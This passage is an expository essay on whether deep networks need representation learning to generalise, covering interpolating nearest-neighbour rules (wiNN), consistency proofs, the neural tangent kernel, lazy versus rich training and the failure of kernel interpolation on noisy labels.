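# Is representation learning necessary for deep networks to generalise?

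## The claim that local averaging is enough, and the terms it uses

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic (the network's parameters, or weights) in small steps until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. In the process, the inner layers come to describe the input in new terms, and two photographs of cats that differ in almost every pixel may end up with nearly the same description. Researchers call this representation learning, or feature learning. A network generalises when it also gives the right output for inputs outside its training set. The usual account links this ability to feature learning, which the field widely credits for the practical success of deep networks,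 according to *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026).

Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, gave a reason to doubt that account. Mitra, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, pointed to statistical rules that fit every training label exactly, wrong labels included, and whose error still falls to the lowest possible level as data accumulate. These rules average the labels of nearby examples and learn no representation of anything. Their existence, Mitra wrote, seems to indicate that representation learning is "not necessary for achieving statistical consistency in the big data limit", though the same sentence grants that it "may well play a practical role". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

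1. Weighted interpolating nearest neighbours (wiNN), a rule that averages the labels of nearby training examples, fits every training label exactly.
2. For a broad class of problems, in any number of input dimensions, the error of wiNN approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows.
3. wiNN measures nearness by ordinary distance between inputs and learns no representation of them.
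4. So a method can fit noisy data exactly and still reach the lowest possible error in the limit, without learning a representation.

This much is hard to fault. A single example refutes a claim of necessity, and mathematicians have proved the theorem behind step 2.

Mitra also wanted the result to explain deep networks, but the reasoning there is looser because it relies on resemblance. Large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, labelled data sets now contain millions of examples, and natural images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Mitra concluded that networks succeed for the same reason wiNN does, but listed several weak points in the argument. A network of fixed size eventually can no longer fit a growing data set. Nobody knew in 2021 whether networks that grow with their data are consistent for broad classes of functions in any dimension. Mitra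 also called the choice of architecture, such as the convolutional layers of an image classifier, "essential for good performance", so something besides averaging contributes.

Nearly a decade earlier, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, had explained why many in the field expected averaging to fail. A local learner, whose prediction at a point depends mostly on nearby training examples, assumes smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs. Smoothness doesn't reveal a rise or dip in the target where there are no examples, so the learner needs examples to "explicitly map out the wrinkles". The number of wrinkles may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. Suppose photographs of faces vary in angle, lighting and expression, with ten settings of each. A local learner working on pixels needs an example near each of the 1,000 combinations,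 and with ten such factors it needs ten billion examples. A learner with separate features for angle and lighting can apply what it learns about lighting at one angle to all the others.

Bengio and colleagues also compare how many regions of the input different methods can tell apart. Nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees need on the order of N parameters or examples to distinguish N regions. A network whose units respond in combinations can distinguish a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of active units. This measures what the network can express, but doesn't guarantee that training will find the useful distinctions.

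An earlier paper by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, traced the difficulty to how much the target varies rather than to the number of dimensions itself. This matters for Mitra's appeal to the low effective dimension of natural data. Having few directions of variation helps an averaging rule a great deal, but the rule still needs many examples if the label flips back and forth along those directions. Bengio and colleagues still recommended smoothness-based methods, but on top of a learned representation, and noted that this combination amounts to learning the measure of similarity itself.

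Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, came at the matter from neuroscience and sound at first like allies of Mitra. They hold that brains and artificial networks alike are "direct-fit" models, which relate new observations to densely sampled past ones by "simple, local heuristics, like nearest neighbors or averaging", without recovering the rules that generated the data. In one demonstration they trained a small network of three hidden layers, with roughly 180,000 adjustable weights, on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did. Between 5 and 15, and between −15 and −5, it failed. (They call prediction inside the sampled range "interpolation", a separate idea from fitting every training label exactly, which is what the word means in Mitra's argument.)

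Their main example complicates their support for local averaging, because it relies on representation learning. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learns to map images with 145,200 pixel values to points in a 128-dimensional space. Its training objective pulls images of the same person together and keeps different people apart by a margin. Hasson and colleagues describe a network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, a sample dense enough that almost any new face lands near the right cluster. Simple comparison with neighbours works well in this learned space, although they warn against reading too much into what the 128 dimensions mean.

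Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that networks are not the only models that can fit noisy labels and still generalise well. Wilson reproduces the effect on the image data set CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a classical method whose measure of similarity is fixed in advance. But Wilson also writes that representation learning is "largely what sets neural networks apart from other model classes". Most classical models compute $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and training sets only the weights $w$. A network computes $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x, v)$, and training sets $v$ as well, so the features change. Wilson adds that this ability is not unique to networks, since statisticians have long had ways of learning a similarity measure from data. Networks do this efficiently in high dimensions, for reasons Wilson says are not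 entirely clear.

### Generalisation, Bayes error, consistency and interpolation

Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the standard setting for these claims, in which training examples and future examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution over inputs and labels. **Generalisation** then means low expected error on new draws from that distribution. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it means few mistakes on unseen photographs from the same source as the training photographs. The theorems about averaging concern this idealised setting, but practice often departs from it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told *Communications of the ACM* that real-world data sets do not behave like samples from a single well-defined population.

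The **Bayes error** is the error of the best possible rule given full knowledge of the data distribution. It is above zero whenever labels are noisy. For example, suppose a two-class task has clean labels, and we replace a random 20% of them with the results of coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label, so 10% of labels are now wrong. No rule can predict which ones, so the Bayes error is 10%.

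A method is **consistent** if its error approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows without limit. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is not consistent in general. Suppose the classes are perfectly separate except that 5% of labels are wrong. With enough data, the closest example belongs to the right class, but its label or the test label may be wrong. The two labels disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. This is nearly twice the Bayes error of 5%, and a classical theorem shows that the rule's limiting error is at most double the Bayes error. Averaging over *k* neighbours brings the error down to the Bayes level if *k* grows with the data set, but more slowly.

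**Interpolation** means fitting every training label exactly, noise included. The one-nearest-neighbour rule interpolates because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The plain *k*-neighbour average does not, because even at a mislabelled training example it averages the wrong label with the neighbours' labels. Interpolation alone does not ensure generalisation. For example, Mitra mentions a rule that returns the stored label on each training example and zero everywhere else.

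For a long time, then, the familiar neighbour rules offered either interpolation or consistency. wiNN offers both, by giving the neighbours unequal weights. With $r_i$ for the distance from the new input to its $i$-th nearest training example, the prediction is

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{r_{k+1}}{r_i}\right)^{\delta} - 1 .$$

As the new input approaches a training example, $r_i$ goes to zero and the weight $w_i$ grows without bound, so the prediction at that example equals its label. A wrong label does damage only close to its own example. In a case with $k = 4$ and $\delta = 1$, the fifth neighbour is at distance 2. Three neighbours at distance 1 have the correct label 1, and a fourth, mislabelled 0, is at distance 0.01. The mislabelled neighbour gets weight 199 and the others get weight 1 each, so the prediction is about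 0.015, far from the correct label. If the mislabelled neighbour is also at distance 1, the prediction is 0.75, which rounds to the correct class.

### Kernel methods and the neural tangent kernel

A **kernel** is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel $K(x,z) = e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2}$ gives 1 for identical inputs, about 0.61 for inputs at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. The wiNN kernel is *singular*, meaning it tends to infinity as the distance between the two inputs approaches zero.

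Two common ways of predicting with a kernel differ in a way that matters for Mitra's analogy. A **kernel smoother** averages the training labels, weighting each by the similarity of its example to the new input. wiNN is a smoother. A **kernel machine** predicts with $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$ and finds the coefficients $\alpha_i$ by solving a system of linear equations, so that the sum reproduces the training labels. Consider two training examples with labels 1 and 0, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. At the first example, the smoother predicts 1/1.5, or 0.67, instead of 1. The kernel machine solves two equations to get the coefficients 4/3 and −2/3, and predicts exactly 1 and exactly 0 at the two examples. The negative coefficient shows that the kernel machine is not averaging the labels.

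Belkin reports that methods that solve a system of equations usually outperform direct averaging, even when both use the same kernel. He calls this the most puzzling question of machine learning and knows of no compelling theory that explains the gap. wiNN is an averaging method, while the best-understood link between neural networks and kernels leads to kernel machines, which solve such a system. Mitra was aware of the step from averaging to kernel machines and noted that nobody had settled whether kernel machines that interpolate are consistent in general.

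That link goes through the **neural tangent kernel** (NTK). For a network with output $f(w;x)$ and parameters $w$, it is

$$K_w(x,z) = \langle \nabla_w f(w;x),\; \nabla_w f(w;z) \rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w;x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change if each parameter changed slightly. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) treats two inputs as similar when the same parameter changes would move both outputs, so that training on one also shifts the prediction for the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, this kernel approaches a fixed form that stays the same throughout training. That form depends on the network's depth, the type of its units and the spread of its random starting weights, but not on the training data. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*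 (2019) shows that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) makes the same predictions as a kernel machine that uses the NTK.

A network that behaves this way is in the **kernel regime**, also called lazy training, and its inner representations barely move from their random starting point. In the **feature-learning regime**, also called rich training, the representations change to suit the task, and the tangent kernel changes with them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. The regime depends on the scale of the output as well as on width. According to *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026), a large scale puts a network in the kernel regime and a small one puts it in the feature-learning regime.

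A model with three parameters is enough to show the effect of scale. Let the input have two coordinates and let $f(x) = u\,(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$. Its tangent kernel is

$$K(x,z) = u^2\,(x_1 z_1 + x_2 z_2) + (w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2).$$

Suppose the correct output is $2x_1$, so the second coordinate is irrelevant, and the coordinates are uncorrelated in the data. Training starts at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where the kernel weights both coordinates equally, and proceeds in small steps. If $u$ starts at 10, then $w_1$ only has to grow to 0.2, $u$ hardly changes, and the trained kernel still weights the coordinates equally to within a tenth of one per cent. If $u$ starts at 0.1, then $u$ and $w_1$ both grow to about 1.4, and the trained kernel gives the relevant coordinate about twice the weight of the irrelevant one. Both runs fit the data perfectly, but only the run that starts with the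 smaller $u$ learns something about which inputs are alike.

Whether a network learns in the rich or the lazy regime can affect what it generalises to. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that must decide whether two symbols are the same or different, including symbols absent from training. Rich networks reached the best attainable accuracy once they had trained on enough symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations, needed a large amount of training data and were very sensitive to the dimension of the input.

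*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the kernel regime, which has a complete theory of training and generalisation, with the feature-learning regime, which has no comparable toolkit. Theorems about wide networks are therefore mostly about the kernel regime, where networks learn no features, and a reader who finds a proof that "neural networks" generalise should check which regime it assumes.

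### Where a measure of similarity comes from

Every method described so far uses some notion of similarity between inputs to make predictions, and the dispute is largely about where that notion comes from.

The simplest source is raw distance, such as the sum of squared differences between the pixels of two images, which Mitra's wiNN uses. Wilson's example of predicting the angle at which a face is turned shows its weakness, because two faces at the same angle can have very different pixels. Wilson notes that raw distance still works well enough for a face at 60 degrees when there are many examples at 59 and 61. It gives little help when the only examples are at distant angles.

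People can also build similarity into a model by designing features by hand or choosing an architecture. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they are largely insensitive to where an object appears. Arthur Jacot, first author on the NTK paper, told Communications of the ACM that such features "are not learned" but result from the architecture, and that adding them to kernel methods brings a huge improvement. The NTK of a convolutional network is a similarity measure of this kind. It captures much more about how images resemble each other than pixel distance does, and it is constructed without training data.

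Learned similarity is a similarity measure fitted to the task, as in FaceNet. The measure is usually learned with a network, though Wilson's own work on deep kernel learning puts a kernel method on top of a network and trains the two together.

Much confusion comes from conflating these. If a kernel method does well with a convolutional kernel, that is evidence that the task did not require a learned similarity, but it leaves open whether raw distance would have sufficed. If a nearest-neighbour rule does well on the inner representations of a trained network, that is evidence that averaging can serve as the last step, but little evidence that it can replace the training that produced those representations. Mitra's theorem concerns raw distance, so the strongest support for extending it to practice would be a method that uses raw distance and matches trained networks on natural data.

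### What "necessary" can mean

Mitra's sentence is about whether representation learning is necessary for consistency, which a mathematical proof can settle. If one rule without representation learning is consistent, then representation learning is unnecessary for consistency, and no experiment on a finite data set could overturn that conclusion. But consistency doesn't guarantee how quickly a rule's error approaches the optimum. A rule can be consistent even if it needs more examples than anyone could ever collect to get near the optimum.

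An engineer with a data set of fixed size wants to know whether a method without representation learning can reach a low error on it. Bengio and colleagues were addressing this practical question, and their objection does not contradict Mitra's theorem. Mitra addressed it too, by granting representation learning a "practical role" and estimating that about a million labelled examples would be enough if images had an effective dimension near ten. In this practical sense, necessity is a matter of degree. If averaging needs a hundred times as much data as a trained network to reach the same error, then representation learning is a convenience where data are nearly free and indispensable where a doctor has to label each example. The answer may also differ between images, text and tables of measurements.

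Whether trained networks succeed by learning representations is a separate, descriptive question. A network might learn useful features on a task where a fixed kernel would have done as well. It might also change its inner layers without benefit. Belkin raises this possibility, remarking that a kernel's change during training "does not logically imply useful learning". *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) takes its title from the thesis that one can change without the other. Mitra's claim that deep networks succeed because of the same phenomenon as wiNN is also descriptive, and the consistency theorem cannot establish it because the theorem is about a different algorithm.

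In 2021, Belkin left three possibilities open: networks may do something that no kernel machine can, fixed kernels such as the NTK may approximate networks well in practice, or networks may amount to kernel machines whose kernel depends on the training data. If the third is true, Mitra and Wilson are both partly right, because a trained network would predict by comparing new inputs with training inputs, using a similarity measure that it had to learn first. Barak suggested something similar in Communications of the ACM, where he wrote that there may be a right kernel for the data and that neural networks may happen to be a good algorithm for learning it.

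## Proofs that interpolating averages reach the lowest possible error

Mitra's argument depends on a few theorems about noisy labels. Let $\eta(x)$ be the average label of examples at the input $x$. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, this is the probability that an example at $x$ has label 1, and the best possible classifier predicts 1 wherever $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half. A method that estimates $\eta$ well at nearly all inputs therefore gets close to the Bayes error. Interpolation seems to rule this out, because an interpolating method has to output exactly 0 or 1 at every training example, even in a region where $\eta$ is 0.9 throughout.

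### One neighbour and the Hilbert estimate

The one-nearest-neighbour rule falls short of the lowest possible error for this reason. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the rule's error tends to the average of $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$ over all inputs. This is never more than $2R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the Bayes error, which gives the classical bound of twice the Bayes error. With a Bayes error of 30%, the limiting error can be as high as 42%, little better than guessing. The rule does even worse when the labels are noisy measurements and the task is to predict their average, because the prediction includes all the noise in the copied value.

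Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak found the first interpolating rule with a proof of consistency in 1998. Their Hilbert kernel estimate averages all $n$ training labels and weights each by an inverse power of its distance from the new input:

$$\hat\eta(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\|x-x_i\|^{-d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-x_i\|^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The weights are singular, as in wiNN, so the estimate reproduces every label. Donald Shepard had used such weights in 1968 to fill in maps from scattered geophysical measurements, but statisticians mostly avoided them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a standard textbook that dismisses a procedure because it "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". Györfi was the first author of that textbook too.

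The exponent has to equal the dimension $d$. Suppose the examples lie evenly around the new input. The number of examples between distance $r$ and distance $2r$ grows like $r^d$, and with exponent $d$ each has a weight of about $r^{-d}$, so every doubling of the distance contributes about the same total weight. As the data set grows, the closest examples get closer to the input, which adds more doublings, and distant examples' share of the weight shrinks towards zero. With an exponent below $d$, distant examples keep most of the weight however large the data set becomes, and the prediction approaches a vote of the entire training set. With an exponent above $d$, the few closest examples dominate and their noise never averages out.

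Even with the right exponent, the improvement is slow, because the number of doublings grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If a million examples are scattered evenly over a disc and the new input is at its centre, about a third of the weight still falls on examples more than a tenth of the radius away.

### wiNN on four neighbours

The slowness comes from letting every example vote. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra restricted the average to the $k$ nearest neighbours, and the result was wiNN. Their original weights omit the 1 that Mitra's later version subtracts:

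$$w_i=\left(\frac{r_i}{r_{k+1}}\right)^{-\delta},\qquad 0<\delta<\frac d2 ,$$

where $r_i$ is again the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour. In both versions the cut-off at $k$ neighbours keeps the average local, so the exponent $\delta$ no longer has to equal $d$. It only has to be large enough to interpolate, which any positive value is, and small enough to keep the noise under control.

To see the effect of the exponent $\delta$, suppose a prediction uses four neighbours, inputs have three coordinates, the correct class is 1, and the nearest neighbour has the wrong label. The distance $r_{k+1}$ appears in every weight and cancels, so the weights reduce to $r_i^{-\delta}$.

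| Neighbour | Distance | Label | Weight with $\delta=1$ | Weight with $\delta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| 3rd | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4th | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.064 |

With $\delta=1$ the prediction is 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, which rounds to the correct class. The one-nearest-neighbour rule copies the wrong label, 0. With $\delta=3$, outside the permitted range, the prediction is 0.701/1.701, or 0.41, which rounds to the wrong class because a steep weighting comes close to copying the nearest neighbour.

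Suppose the new input moves towards the mislabelled example while, for simplicity, the other three distances stay fixed. With $\delta=1$, the other three neighbours have a combined weight of 1.7, so the wrong label wins when its weight exceeds 1.7, which happens at distances below 0.59. The one-nearest-neighbour rule goes wrong at distances below 1.25. In three dimensions, a ball of radius 0.59 has about 1.3% of the volume of the ball that reaches the fourth neighbour, and a ball of radius 1.25 has 12.5%.

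### The rate, step by step

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved more than consistency, because they also bounded how fast the error falls. They assumed that the inputs spread evenly over a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space (a density that stays above some positive level would also do) and that $\eta$ is smooth in the sense that

$$|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\le A\,\|x-x'\|^{\alpha}.$$

A function with $\alpha=1$ has limited slope, and a smaller $\alpha$ permits sharper changes. The derivation bounds the average of $(\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x))^2$ in four steps.

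**Split the error.** Write each label as $y_i=\eta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero, and let $W_i$ be the weights after division by their sum. Then

$$\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)=\sum_{i} W_i\,\bigl(\eta(x_i)-\eta(x)\bigr)+\sum_i W_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The first sum is the bias, which arises because the neighbours are in slightly different places from the new input. The second comes from the noise, and its average square is the variance. The noise has mean zero wherever the examples are, so on average the squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

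**Bounding the bias.** Every neighbour lies within distance $r_{k+1}$, so each term in the first sum has absolute value at most $A\,r_{k+1}^{\alpha}$, and so does their weighted average. A ball of radius $r$ contains a share of the examples proportional to its volume, which is proportional to $r^d$. If it contains $k$ of the $n$ examples, then $r$ is of order $(k/n)^{1/d}$. The squared bias is therefore at most of order $(k/n)^{2\alpha/d}$.

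**Bound the variance.** A plain average of $k$ labels has variance $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The singular weights could spoil this, since one very close neighbour can take nearly all the weight. Let $t_i=r_i/r_{k+1}$, a number between 0 and 1. Each weight $t_i^{-\delta}$ is at least 1, so the weights sum to at least $k$, and $W_i^2$ is at most $t_i^{-2\delta}/k^2$. For a point placed at random in a $d$-dimensional ball, the average of $t^{-2\delta}$ is

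$$\int_0^1 t^{-2\delta}\,d\,t^{\,d-1}\,dt=\frac{d}{d-2\delta},$$

which is finite only if $\delta<d/2$. This is where the limit on the exponent comes from. The variance is then at most about $\frac{d}{d-2\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$. It still falls as $1/k$, and interpolation costs at most a constant factor.

**Choose $k$.** More neighbours reduce the variance and increase the bias. The best compromise, up to constants, makes the two equal:

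$$\frac1k=\left(\frac kn\right)^{2\alpha/d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=n^{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},\qquad \text{error}\approx\frac1k=n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}} .$$

With $d=2$, $\alpha=1$ and 10,000 examples, this gives $k=100$, and both parts of the error are of order 0.01. With more dimensions the exponent shrinks, so the method needs far more examples to reach the same error.

This rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every function of the given smoothness. If smoothness is all that one knows about a target, a network that learns representations therefore cannot improve on the exponent that averaging achieves. Any advantage from learned representations must come from targets with additional structure, such as dependence on only a few combinations of the input coordinates.

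Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, first showed that an interpolating rule can attain the optimal rate. An early version of the wiNN paper gave a slower rate because its analysis was loose, and their result prompted the tighter analysis above. They average over all examples within a fixed radius $h$ instead of a fixed number of neighbours, with weights $\|x-x_i\|^{-a}$ and $a<d/2$. The best radius is $h=n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$, and a ball of that size contains about $n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ examples, the same number as before. They also extend the result to smoother targets, with $\alpha$ up to 2, provided the input density is also smooth. In that case, neighbours on opposite sides of the new input largely cancel each other's bias.

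Their proof also covers ordinary weights that do not interpolate. The radius $h$ (or the number $k$ in wiNN) smooths the data as usual, and the singularity adds a spike at each example while leaving the smoothing elsewhere unchanged. These methods succeed because they average over a well-chosen neighbourhood, and they would also do so without fitting the noise.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found that a little interpolation does slightly better than none. They compared the constants in front of the rate as $\delta$ rises from zero, where wiNN is the plain $k$-nearest-neighbour average. The error first falls and then rises. A short calculation shows why. For large $k$ and evenly spread neighbours, the singular weights multiply the variance by

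$$\frac{(d-\delta)^2}{d\,(d-2\delta)}=1+\frac{\delta^2}{d\,(d-2\delta)} .$$

When $\delta$ is small, the increase in variance is proportional to $\delta^2$, while the reduction in bias from favouring closer neighbours is proportional to $\delta$, so the total error falls as $\delta$ first rises from zero. In ten dimensions with $\delta=2$ the variance rises by about 7%, far less than the 67% that the cruder bound above allows. Xing and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use, since the plain average is easier to work with.

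They also proved a rate for classification, where the prediction depends only on whether $\hat\eta$ is above or below one half. The regression result directly gives a bound on the excess error of order $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Mistakes are rarer if few inputs have $\eta$ close to one half. Xing and colleagues proved that if the share of inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of one half is at most proportional to $t^{\beta}$, the excess error falls as $n^{-\alpha(\beta+1)/(2\alpha+d)}$, which is again the best possible rate. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $d=2$, this improves the bound from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$.

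These rates all assume inputs that fill a region of $d$-dimensional space. When Mitra applied them to images, he replaced $d$ with a much smaller effective dimension. This substitution is plausible because, in the derivation, $d$ affects the bias only through the number of examples in a small ball, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Why the spikes cost nothing in the limit

In a demonstration by Mitra, wiNN fits 50 points scattered around the line $y=x$ between 0 and 1, with noise whose standard deviation equals the range of the line. With $k=20$, the fitted curve stays close to the line except for narrow spikes up or down to the data points. The predictions are mostly good except at the training examples, where most are poor. Belkin notes that the fraction of inputs with a nearly optimal prediction tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

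A rough count shows how quickly the spikes disappear. Consider a ball that contains $k$ neighbours, and measure distances in units of its radius. A mislabelled example outweighs the others only if its weight $t^{-\delta}$ exceeds their total, which is of order $k$. The new input must therefore lie within a distance of about $k^{-1/\delta}$, and this region occupies a share $k^{-d/\delta}$ of the ball. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, the ball contains $pk$ such regions, and together they occupy a share of about

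$$p\,k\cdot k^{-d/\delta}=p\,k^{\,1-d/\delta}.$$

Since $\delta$ is below $d/2$, the exponent is below −1, and the share shrinks faster than $1/k$. In three dimensions with $\delta=1$ and $k=100$, the spikes take up about one ten-thousandth of $p$. Under the one-nearest-neighbour rule, a mislabelled example determines the prediction throughout the region closer to it than to any other example. Together these regions take up about a fraction $p$ of the space, however many examples there are. The Hilbert estimate is at the boundary between the two cases, with an exponent of $1-d/d=0$. A more precise calculation gives a share of about $p/\log n$, which vanishes, but very slowly.

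The spikes still exist, and someone who searches for them can find them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that if every input has some chance of a wrong label, the misclassified inputs of a consistent interpolating classifier become dense as data accumulate. This means that every input has misclassified inputs arbitrarily close to it, even though a randomly drawn input is almost never misclassified. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak showed that if we fix one input and add training examples one at a time, the Hilbert estimate's prediction at that input almost surely never converges, because every so often a noisy example lands close enough to disturb it. The estimate is still consistent because the chance of a disturbance at any particular data-set size goes to zero.

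Belkin and colleagues suggested that this may explain adversarial examples, inputs that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. Networks too are robust to random disturbances and vulnerable to targeted ones, which gives the idea some support. The theorem shows that such inputs must exist for any consistent method that interpolates noisy labels, but it does not show whether the adversarial examples of real networks come from mislabelled training examples.

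### Why interpolation alone is not enough

Even a sensible-looking interpolating rule can fail to be consistent. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the rule connects neighbouring training points with straight segments, and the true function is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At a fraction $u$ of the way between two neighbouring examples with labels $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the prediction is $(1-u)\varepsilon_1+u\varepsilon_2$. Its average square is $\sigma^2\bigl((1-u)^2+u^2\bigr)$, which comes to $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ when averaged over the segment. More data shortens the segments but doesn't reduce this error, because each prediction still averages only two labels.

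This method is also a limiting case of a kernel machine. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra show that in one dimension, the interpolating kernel machine with the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\kappa|x-z|}$, becomes straight-line interpolation as $\kappa$ goes to zero. The example therefore suggests a wider difficulty for kernel machines, and so for very wide networks in the kernel regime.

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*. They consider ordinary kernels, which stay finite when two inputs coincide, and keep the number of input dimensions fixed as the data set size $n$ grows. Under mild conditions on the kernel, and with noisy labels, the squared error of the interpolating kernel machine is, with high probability, at least a constant times $\sigma^2 n^{-\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon>0$ and sufficiently large $n$. The error therefore falls more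 slowly than any negative power of $n$, if it falls at all. The error of wiNN, by contrast, does fall as a negative power of $n$.

The reason lies in how a kernel machine spends its data. A kernel ranks patterns from smooth to wiggly and gives the $i$-th pattern a strength of about $i^{-\beta}$, for some $\beta>1$. A kernel machine with a penalty $\lambda$ on complicated functions effectively fits only the patterns with a strength above $\lambda$, of which there are about $\lambda^{-1/\beta}$. Each fitted pattern picks up noise with a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, so the total variance is about

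$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\lambda^{-1/\beta}}{n}.$$

A well-chosen penalty keeps this small, and penalised kernel machines reach optimal rates. But interpolation requires the penalty to go to zero. When $\lambda$ is about $n^{-\beta}$, the machine fits about $n$ patterns to $n$ examples, and the variance is about as large as the noise. Li and colleagues proved that the formula holds for penalties almost that small, and reducing the penalty further can only increase the variance.

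As Li and colleagues point out, the bound does not quite prove inconsistency, because how large $n$ must be depends on $\epsilon$. Alexander Rakhlin and Xiyu Zhai proved inconsistency for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, and Simon Buchholz proved it for a family of kernels in every fixed dimension. Li and colleagues' bound also covers the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a sphere. They conclude that a sufficiently wide network of this kind generalises poorly when trained until it fits noisy labels exactly, and that the good performance of interpolating networks needs a different explanation.

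Experiments seem to show the opposite. Belkin reports that an interpolating kernel machine with the Laplace kernel stays close to the Bayes error even when 80% of the labels are replaced with random ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that the theorems hold the dimension fixed while the amount of data grows, whereas real data sets have many dimensions and a limited number of examples.

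Simplicial interpolation extends joining the dots to higher dimensions. It divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, with training examples at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that its limiting excess squared error is at most $2/(d+2)$ times the noise variance in $d$ dimensions. This factor is two thirds in one dimension, as in the calculation above, one sixth in ten dimensions and about 2% in a hundred. Each prediction averages $d+1$ labels, so increasing the dimension averages out more noise, as a larger neighbourhood does in wiNN. The method is not consistent in any fixed dimension, but in high dimension its excess error may be too small to notice.

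### Networks that turn into averages

In 2021 Mitra left open whether interpolating networks could be consistent in every input dimension, even if their size grew without limit. The results on kernel interpolation gave little reason to expect that they could. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, got around those results by letting both depth and width go to infinity.

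They start from a fully connected network of infinite width, which predicts like a kernel machine with the NTK. They then add layers without limit and ask which classifier results. The answer depends on the activation function $\phi$, the function that each unit applies to its summed input. Let $z$ be a random number from the standard normal distribution, and define

$$A=\mathbb E[\phi(z)],\qquad A'=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)],\qquad B'=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)^2],$$

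with $\phi$ scaled so that $\mathbb E[\phi(z)^2]=1$. Three cases follow.

| Condition | Classifier in the limit | Example of $\phi(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A=0$ and $A'\neq0$ | Singular-kernel classifier | $\bigl(x^3+(\sqrt6-3)x\bigr)/\sqrt{12}$ |
| $A=0$ and $A'=0$ | One nearest neighbour | $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ |
| $A\neq0$ | Majority vote of the training set | ReLU |

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two inputs of length 1, so identical inputs have a similarity of 1. Each layer transforms this similarity by a fixed formula that depends on $\phi$. For the cubic function in the table, the formula is $s\mapsto\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12 s^3$. Over five layers, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17, while a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.31, 0.17, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02. Both approach zero, but the ratio between them grows from 1.8 to about 7.5 and then levels off just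 below 8. Identical inputs keep a similarity of 1. After rescaling, the limit is a singular kernel, which is finite for different inputs and infinite for identical ones. The NTK combines the similarities from all layers and has a singularity of the same order.

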